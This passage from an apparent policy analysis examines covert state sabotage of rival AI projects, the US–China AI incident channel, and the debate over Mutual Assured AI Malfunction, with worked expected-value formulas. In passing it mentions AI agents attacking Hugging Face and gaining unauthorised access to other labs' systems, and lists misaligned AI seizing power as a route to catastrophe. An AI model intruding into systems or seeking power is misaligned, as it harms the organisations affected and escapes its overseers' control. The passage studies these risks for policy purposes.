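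Israel similarly waited until 2018 to officially admit that it had bombed a suspected Syrian reactor in September 2007. Syria denied that the building was a reactor and did not retaliate. An open boast by Israel would have made it much harder for the Syrian government to hold back.

A government that finds a foreign agent in an AI laboratory could react in the same way, by quietly expelling the agent, repairing the damage and sabotaging something of similar value. Its rival would understand the message, and neither public would demand a war.

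This depends on both governments keeping the secret, which is harder in AI because private companies own most of the targets. A company may have to tell customers and investors about a serious breach, and its employees may talk to reporters. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack by OpenAI's agents within days. Security companies exposed both Stuxnet and fast16, so the governments involved did not choose when the public found out.

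Pretending also requires the target to be able to recognise the limits its rival is observing. Soviet pilots stayed away from certain areas, and American commanders could see that they did. But a developer that finds one corrupted file doesn't know whether the saboteur stopped there, and may assume the sabotage went much further.

Secrecy also makes the first attack more tempting. Mueller notes that threats of retaliation work poorly against sabotage that nobody can trace. In the example above, a government that expects to stay hidden might put the chance that an operation leads to open conflict at 0.5%, for an expected loss of only 1. It would then carry out many operations that it would reject if it expected exposure. If it carried out 20 a year and their risks were independent, the chance that at least one led to open conflict would be 1 − 0.995^20, or about 10%. Secrecy may therefore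 increase the overall risk of open conflict even though it reduces the risk from each operation.

### What happens when sabotage fails

Sabotage that achieves little may lead the attacker to try something stronger. The United States and Israel began with malware against Iran's centrifuges and, years later, bombed the same plant at Natanz. The covert campaign's failure to remove the fear that motivated it was only one reason for the bombing. Diplomacy had also broken down, and Iran's stock of enriched uranium had grown.

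Suppose a government whose sabotage has failed is considering missile strikes on a rival's data centres. It rates the harm from domination by the rival at 100 and the harm from a war at 200. It thinks the strikes would lower the risk of domination by 20 percentage points but carry a 15% chance of war. The expected benefit is 20 and the expected harm is 30, so it holds back. Then a report suggests that the rival is close to a breakthrough that would be twice as damaging as the government had thought. The expected benefit rises to 40 and the government attacks, although neither the rival's defences nor the risk of war has changed.

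A failed covert operation can also make the next one harder, because the developer tightens its security. An attacker that has lost its secret access must then choose between giving up and using more force.

A state whose covert interference fails may give up rather than attack openly. The United States reportedly used cyber operations against North Korea's missile programme, and when these failed to stop it, the United States did not bomb the launch sites. North Korea could have retaliated against South Korea with artillery, and later with nuclear weapons. The United States and China can do each other far more harm, so their situation is closer to this case than to the Iranian one.

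Neither country could probably destroy the other's AI industry by conventional means, either. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND researcher, argues that neither could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, and that there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. The 2026 model of strikes on compute assumed only several dozen targets, which would be easier to hit, but most of its strikes caused only limited delays. A government that understands this should be less inclined to use missiles, although a panicked one might fire them anyway.

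### *Superpowers and AGI*

In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI*, a detailed study of these choices by Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration. Stokes supposes that AGI is imminent or already exists, without judging whether or when it will arrive, and uses what he calls "informed speculation" to work out how the United States and China might behave.

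Stokes examines four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is close to it, only one has it, and both have it. He warns that the phases may blur together because AGI may not arrive at a clear moment that outsiders could observe. A government planning to attack just before its rival succeeds might therefore never know when to do so.

He also doubts that AGI would automatically bring dominance. A country would have to turn it into wealth, weapons or influence, and for some tasks this might not work or might cost more than the alternatives. He thinks China's AI community is less focused on AGI than Silicon Valley is, although Beijing is giving it a higher priority. Both points lower the expected benefit of a preventive attack on China.

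Stokes recommends that Washington hold a "scenario exercise" on when and how it might intervene to keep China from reaching AGI. Participants in such an exercise work through an imagined crisis, and they could well conclude that every form of intervention is too dangerous. Stokes also recommends preparing to reverse-engineer or steal AGI if China builds it first, and setting up diplomatic channels with China.

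Some press coverage made the report sound more aggressive than it is. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, wrote for Futurism that the report assumes AGI is inevitable and calls for readiness drills that extend to strikes on Chinese data centres. The report supposes AGI for the sake of argument and does not predict it. The exercise it proposes would consider whether and how to intervene, but Wilkins presents it as preparation for intervening.

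The report does discuss the use of force, however. Wilkins quotes it as saying that a state that has fallen behind could sabotage the leader's systems through physical infiltration or cyberattack, and that such cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He takes that state to be the United States, but the phase in question covers either country, so the same reasoning would apply to a Chinese attack on an American project. At an online event a week after publication, Stokes said that American agencies, including the Defense Department and the NSA, should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify action.

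His point about retaliation is consistent with how states have responded to cyberattacks so far. But those attacks did not threaten what the target saw as its best chance of lasting military superiority, or its only protection against a rival gaining it. A government might react differently to losing either one.

### The law of peacetime sabotage

International law has no general rule against sabotage in peacetime, just as it has none against spying. Corn and Jensen, writing for the Lieber Institute, therefore conclude that some data poisoning would be lawful. Whether an operation is lawful depends on what it does and what its sponsor wants to achieve.

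The United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against each other. There are three exceptions: the affected state consents, the Security Council authorises the force, or a state is defending itself against an actual or imminent armed attack. Physical damage is harder to classify than the data poisoning that Corn and Jensen consider. Many lawyers say Stuxnet was a use of force because it broke machines, but no state has said so officially. A missile strike on a data centre would clearly be a use of force, and would normally give the targeted state a right to defend itself.

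Sabotage that falls short of force can still break the rule against intervention, which bars a state from coercing another over matters that are for the other state alone to decide. The purpose of the sabotage matters more than whether the corrupted data belongs to a company or a government. If the United States corrupted Chinese data to dictate Beijing's policy, that might be coercion. The case would be less clear if it only wanted to slow a research project, and Corn and Jensen note that there is little state practice to settle the question.

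Governments also disagree about whether violating another state's sovereignty is enough to make a cyber operation unlawful. France and several other countries hold that it is, while Britain does not accept sovereignty as a separate rule in cyberspace. Britain might therefore consider an operation lawful that France considers unlawful. Even if international law permits an operation, the target state can prosecute a saboteur it catches under its own criminal law.

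A state that suffers an unlawful act may respond with countermeasures, which are steps that would otherwise be unlawful. But building advanced AI does not normally violate anyone's rights, so a worried rival could rarely justify sabotage as a countermeasure. The developer's government might be able to take countermeasures against the saboteur if it could show who was responsible.

Under the same reading of the law, if China corrupted American data and this was not an armed attack, the United States could not lawfully respond with missiles. This may help to contain a conflict, as long as governments care about having a legal case. Uncertainty over whether Stuxnet counted as force helped in a similar way, because a government that avoids calling an act "force" is under less pressure to respond with force. But a permissive reading of the law also removes one reason not to attempt sabotage.

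### The US–China incident channel

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Their leaders had discussed AI in Beijing in May and told officials to arrange further talks. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The proposal left out export controls on chips, one of the main disputes between the two countries.

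Both governments announced the agreement within a week. Their statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the American one uses "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". Donald Trump prefers "Super Intelligence" as a term for AI in general, so the American wording does not limit the channel to systems far beyond human ability. The two countries also created a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, a deadline also reported in Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

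The channel could prevent a misunderstanding over an escaped AI agent. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says that an agent's unauthorised access to systems in either country would be a likely reason for an alert. Each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would have to agree on how serious an incident must be to warrant an alert. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to concentrate on physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. By that standard, an agent that got into a rival laboratory's systems but did no damage might not trigger an alert, even though it could cause great suspicion.

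Deliberate sabotage is harder for the channel to handle, because a government that has secretly damaged a rival's project will not report it and may use the channel to deny it. The denial would be credible only if the government had a record of answering honestly about earlier incidents. Each report also gives the rival some information about the sender's systems, and Triolo thinks the channel's survival depends on how well both sides protect such details.

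Progress on the US-China channel has been slow. In a November speech quoted by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent said that the two countries were still establishing the channel and that he hoped to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that public statements did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

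Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen two days later. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI risks and said AI must always remain under human control. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. Bessent later said the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this. Neither government appears to have announced that the incident channel is working.

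On 16 November, three days before the summit, the United States restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China threatened countermeasures. Chris McGuire, a former American official, told a panel in late 2026 that the modest September agreement might be close to the most the two countries' relations allow.

Such arrangements can easily stop working, as an older channel shows. Since 1998, the American and Chinese armed forces have had an agreement to discuss safety at sea and in the air. China's navy hosted the latest talks in Shanghai during the week of the Shenzhen summit, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). But the meetings stopped for 20 months after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working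 groups in 2027*. A similar dispute could shut down the AI channel when one side most needed to explain an intrusion.

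## Whether mutual threats of sabotage can keep a balance

If governments can't rely on talks to restrain each other's AI projects, threats of sabotage might do so. Supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) expect each side to hold back because it knows the other could wreck its project. Critics doubt that sabotage is reliable enough for such a threat to work.

### The argument for MAIM

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that superintelligence endangers a rival whether the developer keeps control of its AI or loses it, so the rival has a strong reason to stop the project. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the rival also has the means. Frontier data centres are so large and give off so much heat that developers can't easily put them underground, most laboratories have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. On this argument,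 a government planning a bid for dominance must expect to lose the project before it succeeds, so it holds back, and its rival does the same.

Delaney distinguishes this argument's prediction (descriptive MAIM) from its recommendation (normative MAIM). The prediction is that states will threaten or sabotage dangerous projects and that their rivals will give way. The recommendation is that governments should preserve this situation and make it safer. A reader can accept the prediction but reject the recommendation, and conclude, for example, that a country should protect its data centres before the sabotage starts.

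*Superintelligence Strategy* presents MAIM as the existing default between great powers. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article by the same three authors, says only that states "may soon enter" such a standoff, and predicts that it will become the default as governments recognise the possibility. This weaker claim is easier to defend. MIRI asked in April 2025 why nobody could yet see threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress, apart from export controls. Covert sabotage might go unseen, but a threat deters only if the other side knows about it.

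To preserve the standoff, Hendrycks and Khoja want states to explain which AI activities would lead them to attack and how they would escalate. They also want talks and inspections, and they want states to avoid protecting their projects so heavily that a rival sees the protection itself as a drastic escalation. They hope these measures would hold off a destabilising race for some years, until states can move to a balance they can verify.

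### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which a country that launched a nuclear attack could expect a devastating one in return. MAD relies on retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state disrupts its rival's project before it can produce the weapon or advantage the rival wants.

Hendrycks and Khoja compare this with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The methods are similar, but the threat of disruption didn't make Iran give up the programme, though it may have made Iran more cautious about building a weapon.

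Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work. A nuclear attack is an unmistakable trigger, the victim can see it coming, and it knows who launched it. The victim's own weapons would survive the attack, and enough of them would reach their targets. Nuclear weapons don't escape their owners' control, and both sides understand all this. Wildeford and Delaney think AI lacks some of these features and may lack the others.

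Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this criticism judges MAIM by the standards of a different kind of deterrence. A state that sabotages a project in advance doesn't need an arsenal that survives a first strike, and it can discourage the project without anyone proving who was responsible. They are right on both points, but a saboteur still has to see the project, recognise the danger and attack successfully, so the other objections remain.

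The difference in method also affects how strongly the threat deters. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic model of the race to AGI, gives a formula for a nuclear first strike that can be adapted to MAIM. Let π be the probability that a bid for victory succeeds, V the value of success, D the harm that follows failure, and I the cost of making the attempt. The bid is worthwhile if

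π·V − (1 − π)·D − I > 0

so V has to be greater than

V* = (I + (1 − π)·D) / π

A failed nuclear strike is disastrous for the attacker because the victim retaliates. The paper argues that no similar threat restrains a race to AGI. The loser could not retaliate against a winner that controlled AGI, and if the winner lost control of it, the loser would suffer too, so holding back would not keep a competitor safe.

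MAIM is meant to supply the missing restraint by making π small. But if sabotage destroys only the project, the country loses nothing beyond what it spent, so D is zero. The table shows how valuable victory must be for a bid to be worthwhile when I is 10.

| Chance that the bid succeeds | Failure costs only the project (D = 0) | Failure also brings nuclear retaliation (D = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 9,100 |
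| 50% | 20 | 1,020 |
| 90% | 11 | 122 |

For sabotage alone to deter as strongly as retaliation does in the top row, it would have to work about 99.9% of the time.

In this simple model, mutual restraint is a Nash equilibrium whenever V is below V* for both sides, meaning that neither side can gain by changing only its own choice. The LessWrong post *the jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* therefore goes too far when it calls MAIM demonstrably false for not settling into such an equilibrium. The post's concern about miscalculation is better founded, because each government has to guess how much its rival values victory and how the rival rates its chances of success.

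### MIRI's seven conditions

MIRI's essay tests MAIM against a checklist based on earlier deterrence research, including work by Michael Mazarr of RAND. Hendrycks and Khoja offer some answer to each of MIRI's doubts, though they don't go through the list point by point.

| Condition for deterrence | MIRI's doubt about MAIM | Reply by Hendrycks and Khoja |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can take the unwanted action without crossing the red line | A model built for ordinary programming may also be able to automate AI research | An intelligence recursion is a specific activity that states can single out |
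| The other side can monitor the line | Progress surprises even the developers | States can spy now and inspect later |
| States can communicate the line clearly | *Superintelligence Strategy* doesn't define it precisely | Talks, deliberate ambiguity and early attacks can all convey it |
| The threatening state is able to act | Sabotage delays a project but probably can't stop it | Data centres and chip supplies are exposed, and defending them would take significant time and effort |
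| It is willing to act | Open attacks risk escalation and diplomatic damage | Norms will change as officials grasp the danger |
| The threatened cost exceeds the gain | Delay is a small price for world dominance | Pressure can still slow the project and steer it towards safer methods |
| The target weighs costs and benefits | Fear or ambition may lead it to take extreme risks | A state that expected a robust response would not pursue dominance at all costs |

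On the last condition, MIRI concedes that governments' caution could help MAIM work. A government might refuse to risk a huge investment in a project that a rival will probably sabotage, even if the expected gain is positive.

MIRI considers the main problem to be the lack of clear red lines that outsiders can monitor. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a solution in which a state uses the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI considers this circular, because the threat is believable only if the state can already tell when its rival has crossed a red line, and it needs the inspections to do that.

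MIRI suggests that a state that cannot find a rival's hidden AI projects could threaten what it can see, such as harmless AI projects or targets unrelated to AI, until the rival allows inspections. MIRI says this appears to be unprecedented and expects states to resist such blackmail. A rival that gave in might also show the inspectors only what it wanted them to see.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose a milder solution, in which governments first rely on espionage for evidence and later add inspections. This could work while spies can still get into the laboratories. But even good spies may misjudge a sudden advance, and developers' 2026 security improvements make spying harder. If a government waited until its spies had lost access, it would have to demand inspections without knowing what it was threatening to attack.

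MIRI prefers much earlier red lines, drawn at advanced chip factories or at the concentration of compute in data centres, which outsiders can monitor far more easily than a new algorithm. Such limits would prevent advanced AI altogether and delay some of its benefits, a drawback MIRI accepts. They would also be harder to introduce now than in 2025, because both countries have kept building. A limit below the existing stock of chips would require owners to switch some off, while a higher one might come too late.

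### Red lines that a rival can approach slowly

Even with a well-chosen red line, a government may not know when to act. Wildeford and Delaney warn of "salami slicing", in which a country advances in steps too small to justify an attack. MIRI makes the same point about AI research, where better models take over the work gradually.

The danger is that the most important steps in automating research could look no bigger to a rival than earlier ones. If AI does a share a of all research work, and does it almost instantly, research speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − a). When the share rises from 50% to 55%, research goes from twice to about 2.2 times its speed without AI. When the share rises from 90% to 95%, research goes from 10 to 20 times that speed. A rival would see a rise of five percentage points in both cases. Real experiments also take computing time, which limits the speedup, but the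 danger could remain.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise red line. American generals have indicated that the United States could answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and nobody has tested how destructive the attack would have to be. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries. Russia doesn't know exactly what would cause NATO to shoot one down, but it would probably take more risks if it knew that NATO never would.

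These examples support the general case for ambiguity, but they involve sudden acts with a visible victim. A power cut or an aircraft crossing a border happens at a particular moment, whereas a research project may become threatening over many months. Even Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threshold as vague as "AGI" would not work.

The American nuclear threat also supports the case against MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which said that the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. China would have to consider that before attacking an American data centre. An ambiguous threat that protects the power grid may protect an AI project from sabotage too.

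Wildeford and Delaney argue that existing norms are another obstacle, because governments regard training an AI model as legitimate and firing missiles at a data centre as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that norms adapt to strategic realities, and that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. But governments accepted MAD only after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what nuclear weapons could do. They might get no equally clear warning about superintelligence before one country had it.

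### Threats that cost no more than giving up

Even a government that recognises the line and believes the threat may go ahead, according to Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND. In a passage Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they point out that a state loses about as much by halting its AI development as it would if a rival sabotaged it, because either way it loses the programme.

Under the formula, a government that defies the threat keeps a chance of V, which it would give up by obeying. If sabotage succeeds, it loses only I, the cost of trying, which may be small compared with the value it places on superintelligence. Defiance is more tempting if the government suspects its rival of continuing in secret, because holding back then risks domination by that rival.

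Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threats would be useful even against a government determined to continue. Mild interference at first would show the government that its rivals were alarmed and ready to do more. If the rivals threatened severe sabotage only in response to the most dangerous methods, such as an intelligence recursion, the government might choose safer ones. It would also have to put money and effort into protection that could have gone into research. If it ignored the interference and threats and hardened its project, its rivals would have "ample confirmation" of its belligerence.

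A rival could easily mistake ordinary security at AI companies for preparations to seek dominance. Companies also protect their models from criminals and from their own staff, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists securing model weights among the measures that *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes.

The RAND researchers also call threats of sabotage unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act and sabotage would be self-defence. Their reply is reasonable if a government really is making such a bid. But a country that is ahead in commercial AI can appear to be bidding for dominance when it has not decided to, and it would see sabotage as aggression.

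In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr adds that a country that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked it could prevent the attack, so threats of sabotage would encourage it to hurry or hide its work. He and his colleagues fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side studies the other's research with near paranoia.

### Delaney's estimate

Delaney puts numbers on the prediction for the case in which the United States leads and China interferes. He estimates three conditional probabilities:

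- China expects a unilateral American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless: 70%.
- If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months: 60%.
- If both are true, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war: 60%.

Multiplying them gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252, or about 25%. The table changes one premise at a time.

| Assumption changed | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
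| None | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 25% |
| China almost certainly expects to lose its power | 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 32% |
| China probably doesn't expect this | 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 11% |
| Attacks are unlikely to cause six months' delay | 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.6 | 8% |
| The United States is very likely to back down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.9 | 38% |
| The United States will probably keep going | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.3 | 13% |

Certainty about any one premise would raise the result to 42% at most. For the result to exceed 50%, each of the three premises would have to be around 80% likely.

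A reader commenting on Delaney's essay gives probabilities of 90%, 95% and 70%, which multiply to about 60%. Much of the increase comes from an easier test, because the 95% is the chance that China tries low-level sabotage, even if it doesn't cause a six-month delay. The reader thinks the chance of direct strikes is only 20% and gives extreme MAIM a probability of about 17%, although 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.7 is about 13%.

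Changing one premise often changes another. If the United States promised severe retaliation, China might be less likely to attack and the United States less likely to back down. Lowering both probabilities to 40% cuts the result to 11%.

The 25% estimate mainly covers the case in which China attacks effectively and the United States then gives way, so it isn't quite the probability that deterrence works. Delaney counts the second premise as true only if attacks delay American AI. If China's threats alone convinced the United States not to race, China wouldn't need to attack, and the calculation would leave out the clearest success for MAIM.

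Delaney's 60% for the second premise looks high for covert interference alone. Hidden damage to hardware is mostly estimated to cause delays of weeks, and only repeated sabotage or a fault that goes undetected for a long time seems likely to delay a leading developer by six months. Open strikes could cause longer delays but are much riskier. Delaney notes that if China struck with long-range missiles, the United States apparently couldn't know the strike was non-nuclear, so a conventional attack on a data centre could look like the start of a nuclear war.

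The third premise may be somewhat safer. The reader with the higher estimates thinks American hawks could respond to mutual sabotage by calling for more cyberattacks on China's projects instead of a wider war. But this would meet only part of what Delaney means by backing down, because the United States would avoid war without giving up its own project.

### What Beijing seems to think

The first premise depends on the beliefs of Chinese leaders, and most of the published argument about MAIM comes from American researchers, who have to infer those beliefs. Mazarr writes that, according to most reports, Chinese experts see a gradual competition, not an approaching moment of profound strategic disadvantage. In this view, putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model, and open models could bring China lasting influence abroad.

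Delaney adds that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Another reader of his essay doubts that senior party officials would risk a war over the possibility, because it would seem outlandish to them and the heads of Chinese technology companies could assure them that China was only slightly behind.

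Governments can also hold mistaken beliefs for a long time. The reader with the higher estimates mentions the Soviet Union, where official support for a false theory of genetics held back research on biological weapons for decades. But this reader expects Beijing to take AI more seriously once it has suffered damaging AI-assisted cyberattacks.

If Chinese leaders see AI development as a gradual competition, they have little reason to attack American projects now. The present calm would then be a poor test of MAIM, since China might be holding back because it isn't worried enough to make threats. American officials who assumed that Beijing accepted the logic of MAIM could also misread ordinary espionage as a warning.

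### When sabotage only delays

A threat can be useful even if the sabotage would only delay a project. If a country leads by four months and its rival can delay it by six, the leader can't count on finishing first. If the rival carries out the threat, it takes the lead and becomes the next target.

If each country can delay the other by more than the gap between them, neither may get far ahead. That would preserve a rough balance of power, but both countries would continue towards more dangerous AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see an advantage of deterrence over a race in that each side slows the other down instead of speeding up its own work. This advantage lasts only as long as both sides can interfere.

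The reader with the higher estimates expects a low-level version of MAIM to work for a few years and then collapse in one of two ways. First, training may become too cheap to monitor. If efficiency keeps tripling every year, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $4 million in five years, since 3^5 is 243. A government could then train the model at a secret site, and its rival might not find out until the run was nearly finished. This calculation assumes a fixed level of capability. If the dangerous capability keeps requiring the largest available data centres, secrecy will remain difficult for longer.

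Alternatively, protection may become too good for sabotage to remain a credible threat. AI agents might test all of a project's code and replace most of the staff whom a foreign intelligence service could recruit. A rival that could no longer get in might give up sabotage and speed up its own work, hoping to stay close behind.

A state might also threaten something worse than sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects become very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, MAIM would depend solely on the threat of missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. MIRI similarly expects that if sabotage can't reliably stop a project, states will shift from trying to block projects to threatening punishment.

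The formula illustrates how much punishment this might take. If sabotage works 90% of the time and the project's cost I is 10, sabotage deters any bid worth less than 100. If it works only half the time, a state would have to threaten an additional harm D of 80 to deter the same bids. That is eight times the cost of the project, so the state would probably have to threaten other targets too.

Threatening punishment also gives up the main advantage of covert interference, because a government can't make the threat without letting its rival know who will carry it out. Even threats of denial are hard to combine with secrecy, since a state that proves it can get into a laboratory may show the developer which weakness to fix. MAIM therefore depends partly on threats that don't need secrecy, such as missile strikes or a blockade of chip supplies.

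### Staying open to attack

MAIM requires both countries to leave their AI projects exposed to sabotage, although each would be safer if only its own were protected. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences. Each side remained vulnerable to retaliation, which reduced the temptation to strike first.

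The comparison with nuclear deterrence also shows a weakness in MAIM without coordination. The two superpowers needed a treaty to stay vulnerable to each other's missiles, and the United States withdrew from it in 2002. Without an agreement on AI, a government that leaves its data centres exposed to sabotage has to trust its rival to do the same.

Delaney suggests that a country that favoured MAIM could build data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and choose not to reach SL5, the highest security level. With weaker security, rivals could see more of its work and disrupt it with cyberattacks instead of missiles. A company would find this hard to accept, because foreign states could also steal its models more easily. Its customers, insurers and government would all have reason to object.

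A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's essay who defends MAIM accepts that states would have to work to stay vulnerable to sabotage as AI needs less centralised compute and projects become more secret. The commenter thinks a state could enforce some limits alone, for example by threatening to attack a large underground data centre. But such a threat could create a reason to attack before the data centre was finished, just because it would be harder to destroy later. Other measures, such as keeping compute in a few known places, would need both sides' agreement.

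A country could also protect its project with threats of retaliation instead of physical defences. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* describes a 2022 proposal by Baum and colleagues that rival AI powers could coexist fairly peacefully if each threatened to retaliate for attacks on essential AI infrastructure. If such threats worked, nobody would dare to sabotage a dangerous project, and MAIM would fail. The commenter calls threats of all-out retaliation "effective hardening" and considers them plausible but destabilising.

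Hardening AI projects against interference is risky because it may leave a frightened rival with no mild option. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. So a bargain between the United States and China might not be enough to keep the peace.

Two RAND publications from 2026 still recommend resilience. Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses Cold War logic, because peace then depended on neither side being able to strike first and escape retaliation, whereas MAIM makes striking first the normal means of control. He recommends that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that each hide, disperse and defend its own. Frelinger and Mueller propose adding ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, so that the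 United States could avoid disaster even if it didn't win the race.

The choice between exposure and resilience depends largely on how quickly AI could give one country a decisive advantage. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to advance unevenly across fields, which would give a resilient country time to respond. If he is wrong and one country pulls far ahead within months, resilience would make it harder for rivals to sabotage that country's project before it could dominate them.

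### From threats to verified agreement

Hendrycks and Khoja describe deterrence as an "organic pathway" to cooperation, and don't think states should rely on exposed data centres and fear indefinitely. Governments rarely accept intrusive inspections without a strong reason, and the danger of sabotage might provide one. A country could let inspectors confirm where its chips were and what they were being used for, so that its rival had less reason to attack them. If inspectors found a violation, the threat of sabotage would help enforce the agreement.

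Delaney agrees that both countries would have an interest in developing verification once such a standoff existed. Without it, each would feel pressure to break out first, in case the other was already doing so. He also thinks that if China feared superintelligence enough to attack American projects, it would probably accept limits on its own projects. An American government would find it easier to slow down in return for Chinese limits than under a one-sided threat.

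A state threatened with sabotage may reveal more about its AI projects to reassure its rival, or hide them from attack. Information that reassures a rival can also help it choose targets, so a government that expects sabotage has reason to refuse inspectors. This could undermine Hendrycks and Khoja's approach, which needs each side to fear sabotage enough to negotiate but still trust the other enough to let inspectors into its data centres.

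Governments can develop verification without first threatening each other. Delaney recommends researching it whatever policy a country prefers, because it would keep open the option of enforcing a pause. The planned US–China incident channel is much more limited, since a warning about an accident doesn't let either side check what the other is building.

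## Whether interference lowers or raises catastrophic risk

A verified agreement and a campaign of sabotage might delay dangerous AI by the same number of months but leave very different risks of catastrophe. The risk depends on how developers use the delay and how they and their governments behave afterwards.

### How extra time could help

Delay gives researchers more time for alignment, the work of making AI systems act as their developers or users intend. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain the value of delay with a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. A developer's safety range ends at the most capable AI it could build or use safely. Its capability frontier is the most capable AI it has built or used so far. Safety research extends the range, other research advances the frontier, and danger begins when the frontier passes the safety range. To avoid this, a developer must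 both see the danger coming and be able to stop. If competition prevents it from stopping, outside interference might hold the frontier back instead.

Slower progress also gives safety researchers more time with each generation of AI. If a developer moves half as fast, it takes twice as long to replace each model, so its safety researchers have twice as long to study that model and use it in their work.

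Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways AI could cause a catastrophe, which they define as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. Better alignment deals directly with only one of them, misaligned AI seizing power. The other four are people misusing AI that obeys them, states starting a preventive war, repeated disruptions ending in collapse, and people gradually handing control to machines. Reducing those risks also requires laws, public debate and agreements between states, which take time however good the technology is.

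Delaying a project reduces risk most when the project is reckless. If the leading developer has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe and a more careful competitor has a 10% chance, delaying the leader until the competitor overtakes it lowers the risk by 20 percentage points. But if the careful developer is ahead and a saboteur mistakenly delays it until the reckless one overtakes it, the risk rises by the same amount. States are also likely to target the project that threatens them most, or the one they can infiltrate, which may not be the most reckless.

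Pressure to negotiate could be more valuable than the delay. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that deterrence and cooperation might complement each other, since deterrence would provide time and cooperation would help researchers achieve more in that time. They add that too much hostility could destroy most of the cooperation.

Supporters of racing argue that delay does little for safety because alignment research depends on advanced AI. Results from weak systems may not apply to stronger ones, and stronger systems could do some of the research themselves. If this argument is right, a year's delay improves safety much less before such systems exist than afterwards.

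### Why a month gained by sabotage may be worth less

Safety researchers at an AI developer use the same chips, code and models as their colleagues, so sabotage can stop their work too. If sabotage stops all work for six months, the developer reaches dangerous capabilities six months later, with no more safety research than it would have had without the delay.

A rough formula for the extra safety research a delay provides is

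gain = k·d − c·T

Here d is the delay in months, k is the rate of safety work during the delay compared with normal, c is the share of safety work the developer cuts afterwards, and T is the number of months from the end of the delay until the AI becomes dangerous. The table uses invented figures, with T at 24 months.

| Cause of the delay | Delay | Safety work during it | Later cut | Gain in safety research |
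|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, with staff and chips moved to safety | 6 months | Twice normal | None | 12 months |
| Agreement, with safety work unchanged | 6 months | Normal | None | 6 months |
| Sabotage, with no change in priorities | 6 months | Half normal | None | 3 months |
| Sabotage, after which the developer hurries | 6 months | Half normal | 10% | 0.6 months |
| Brief sabotage, after which the developer hurries | 1 month | Half normal | 10% | A loss of 1.9 months |

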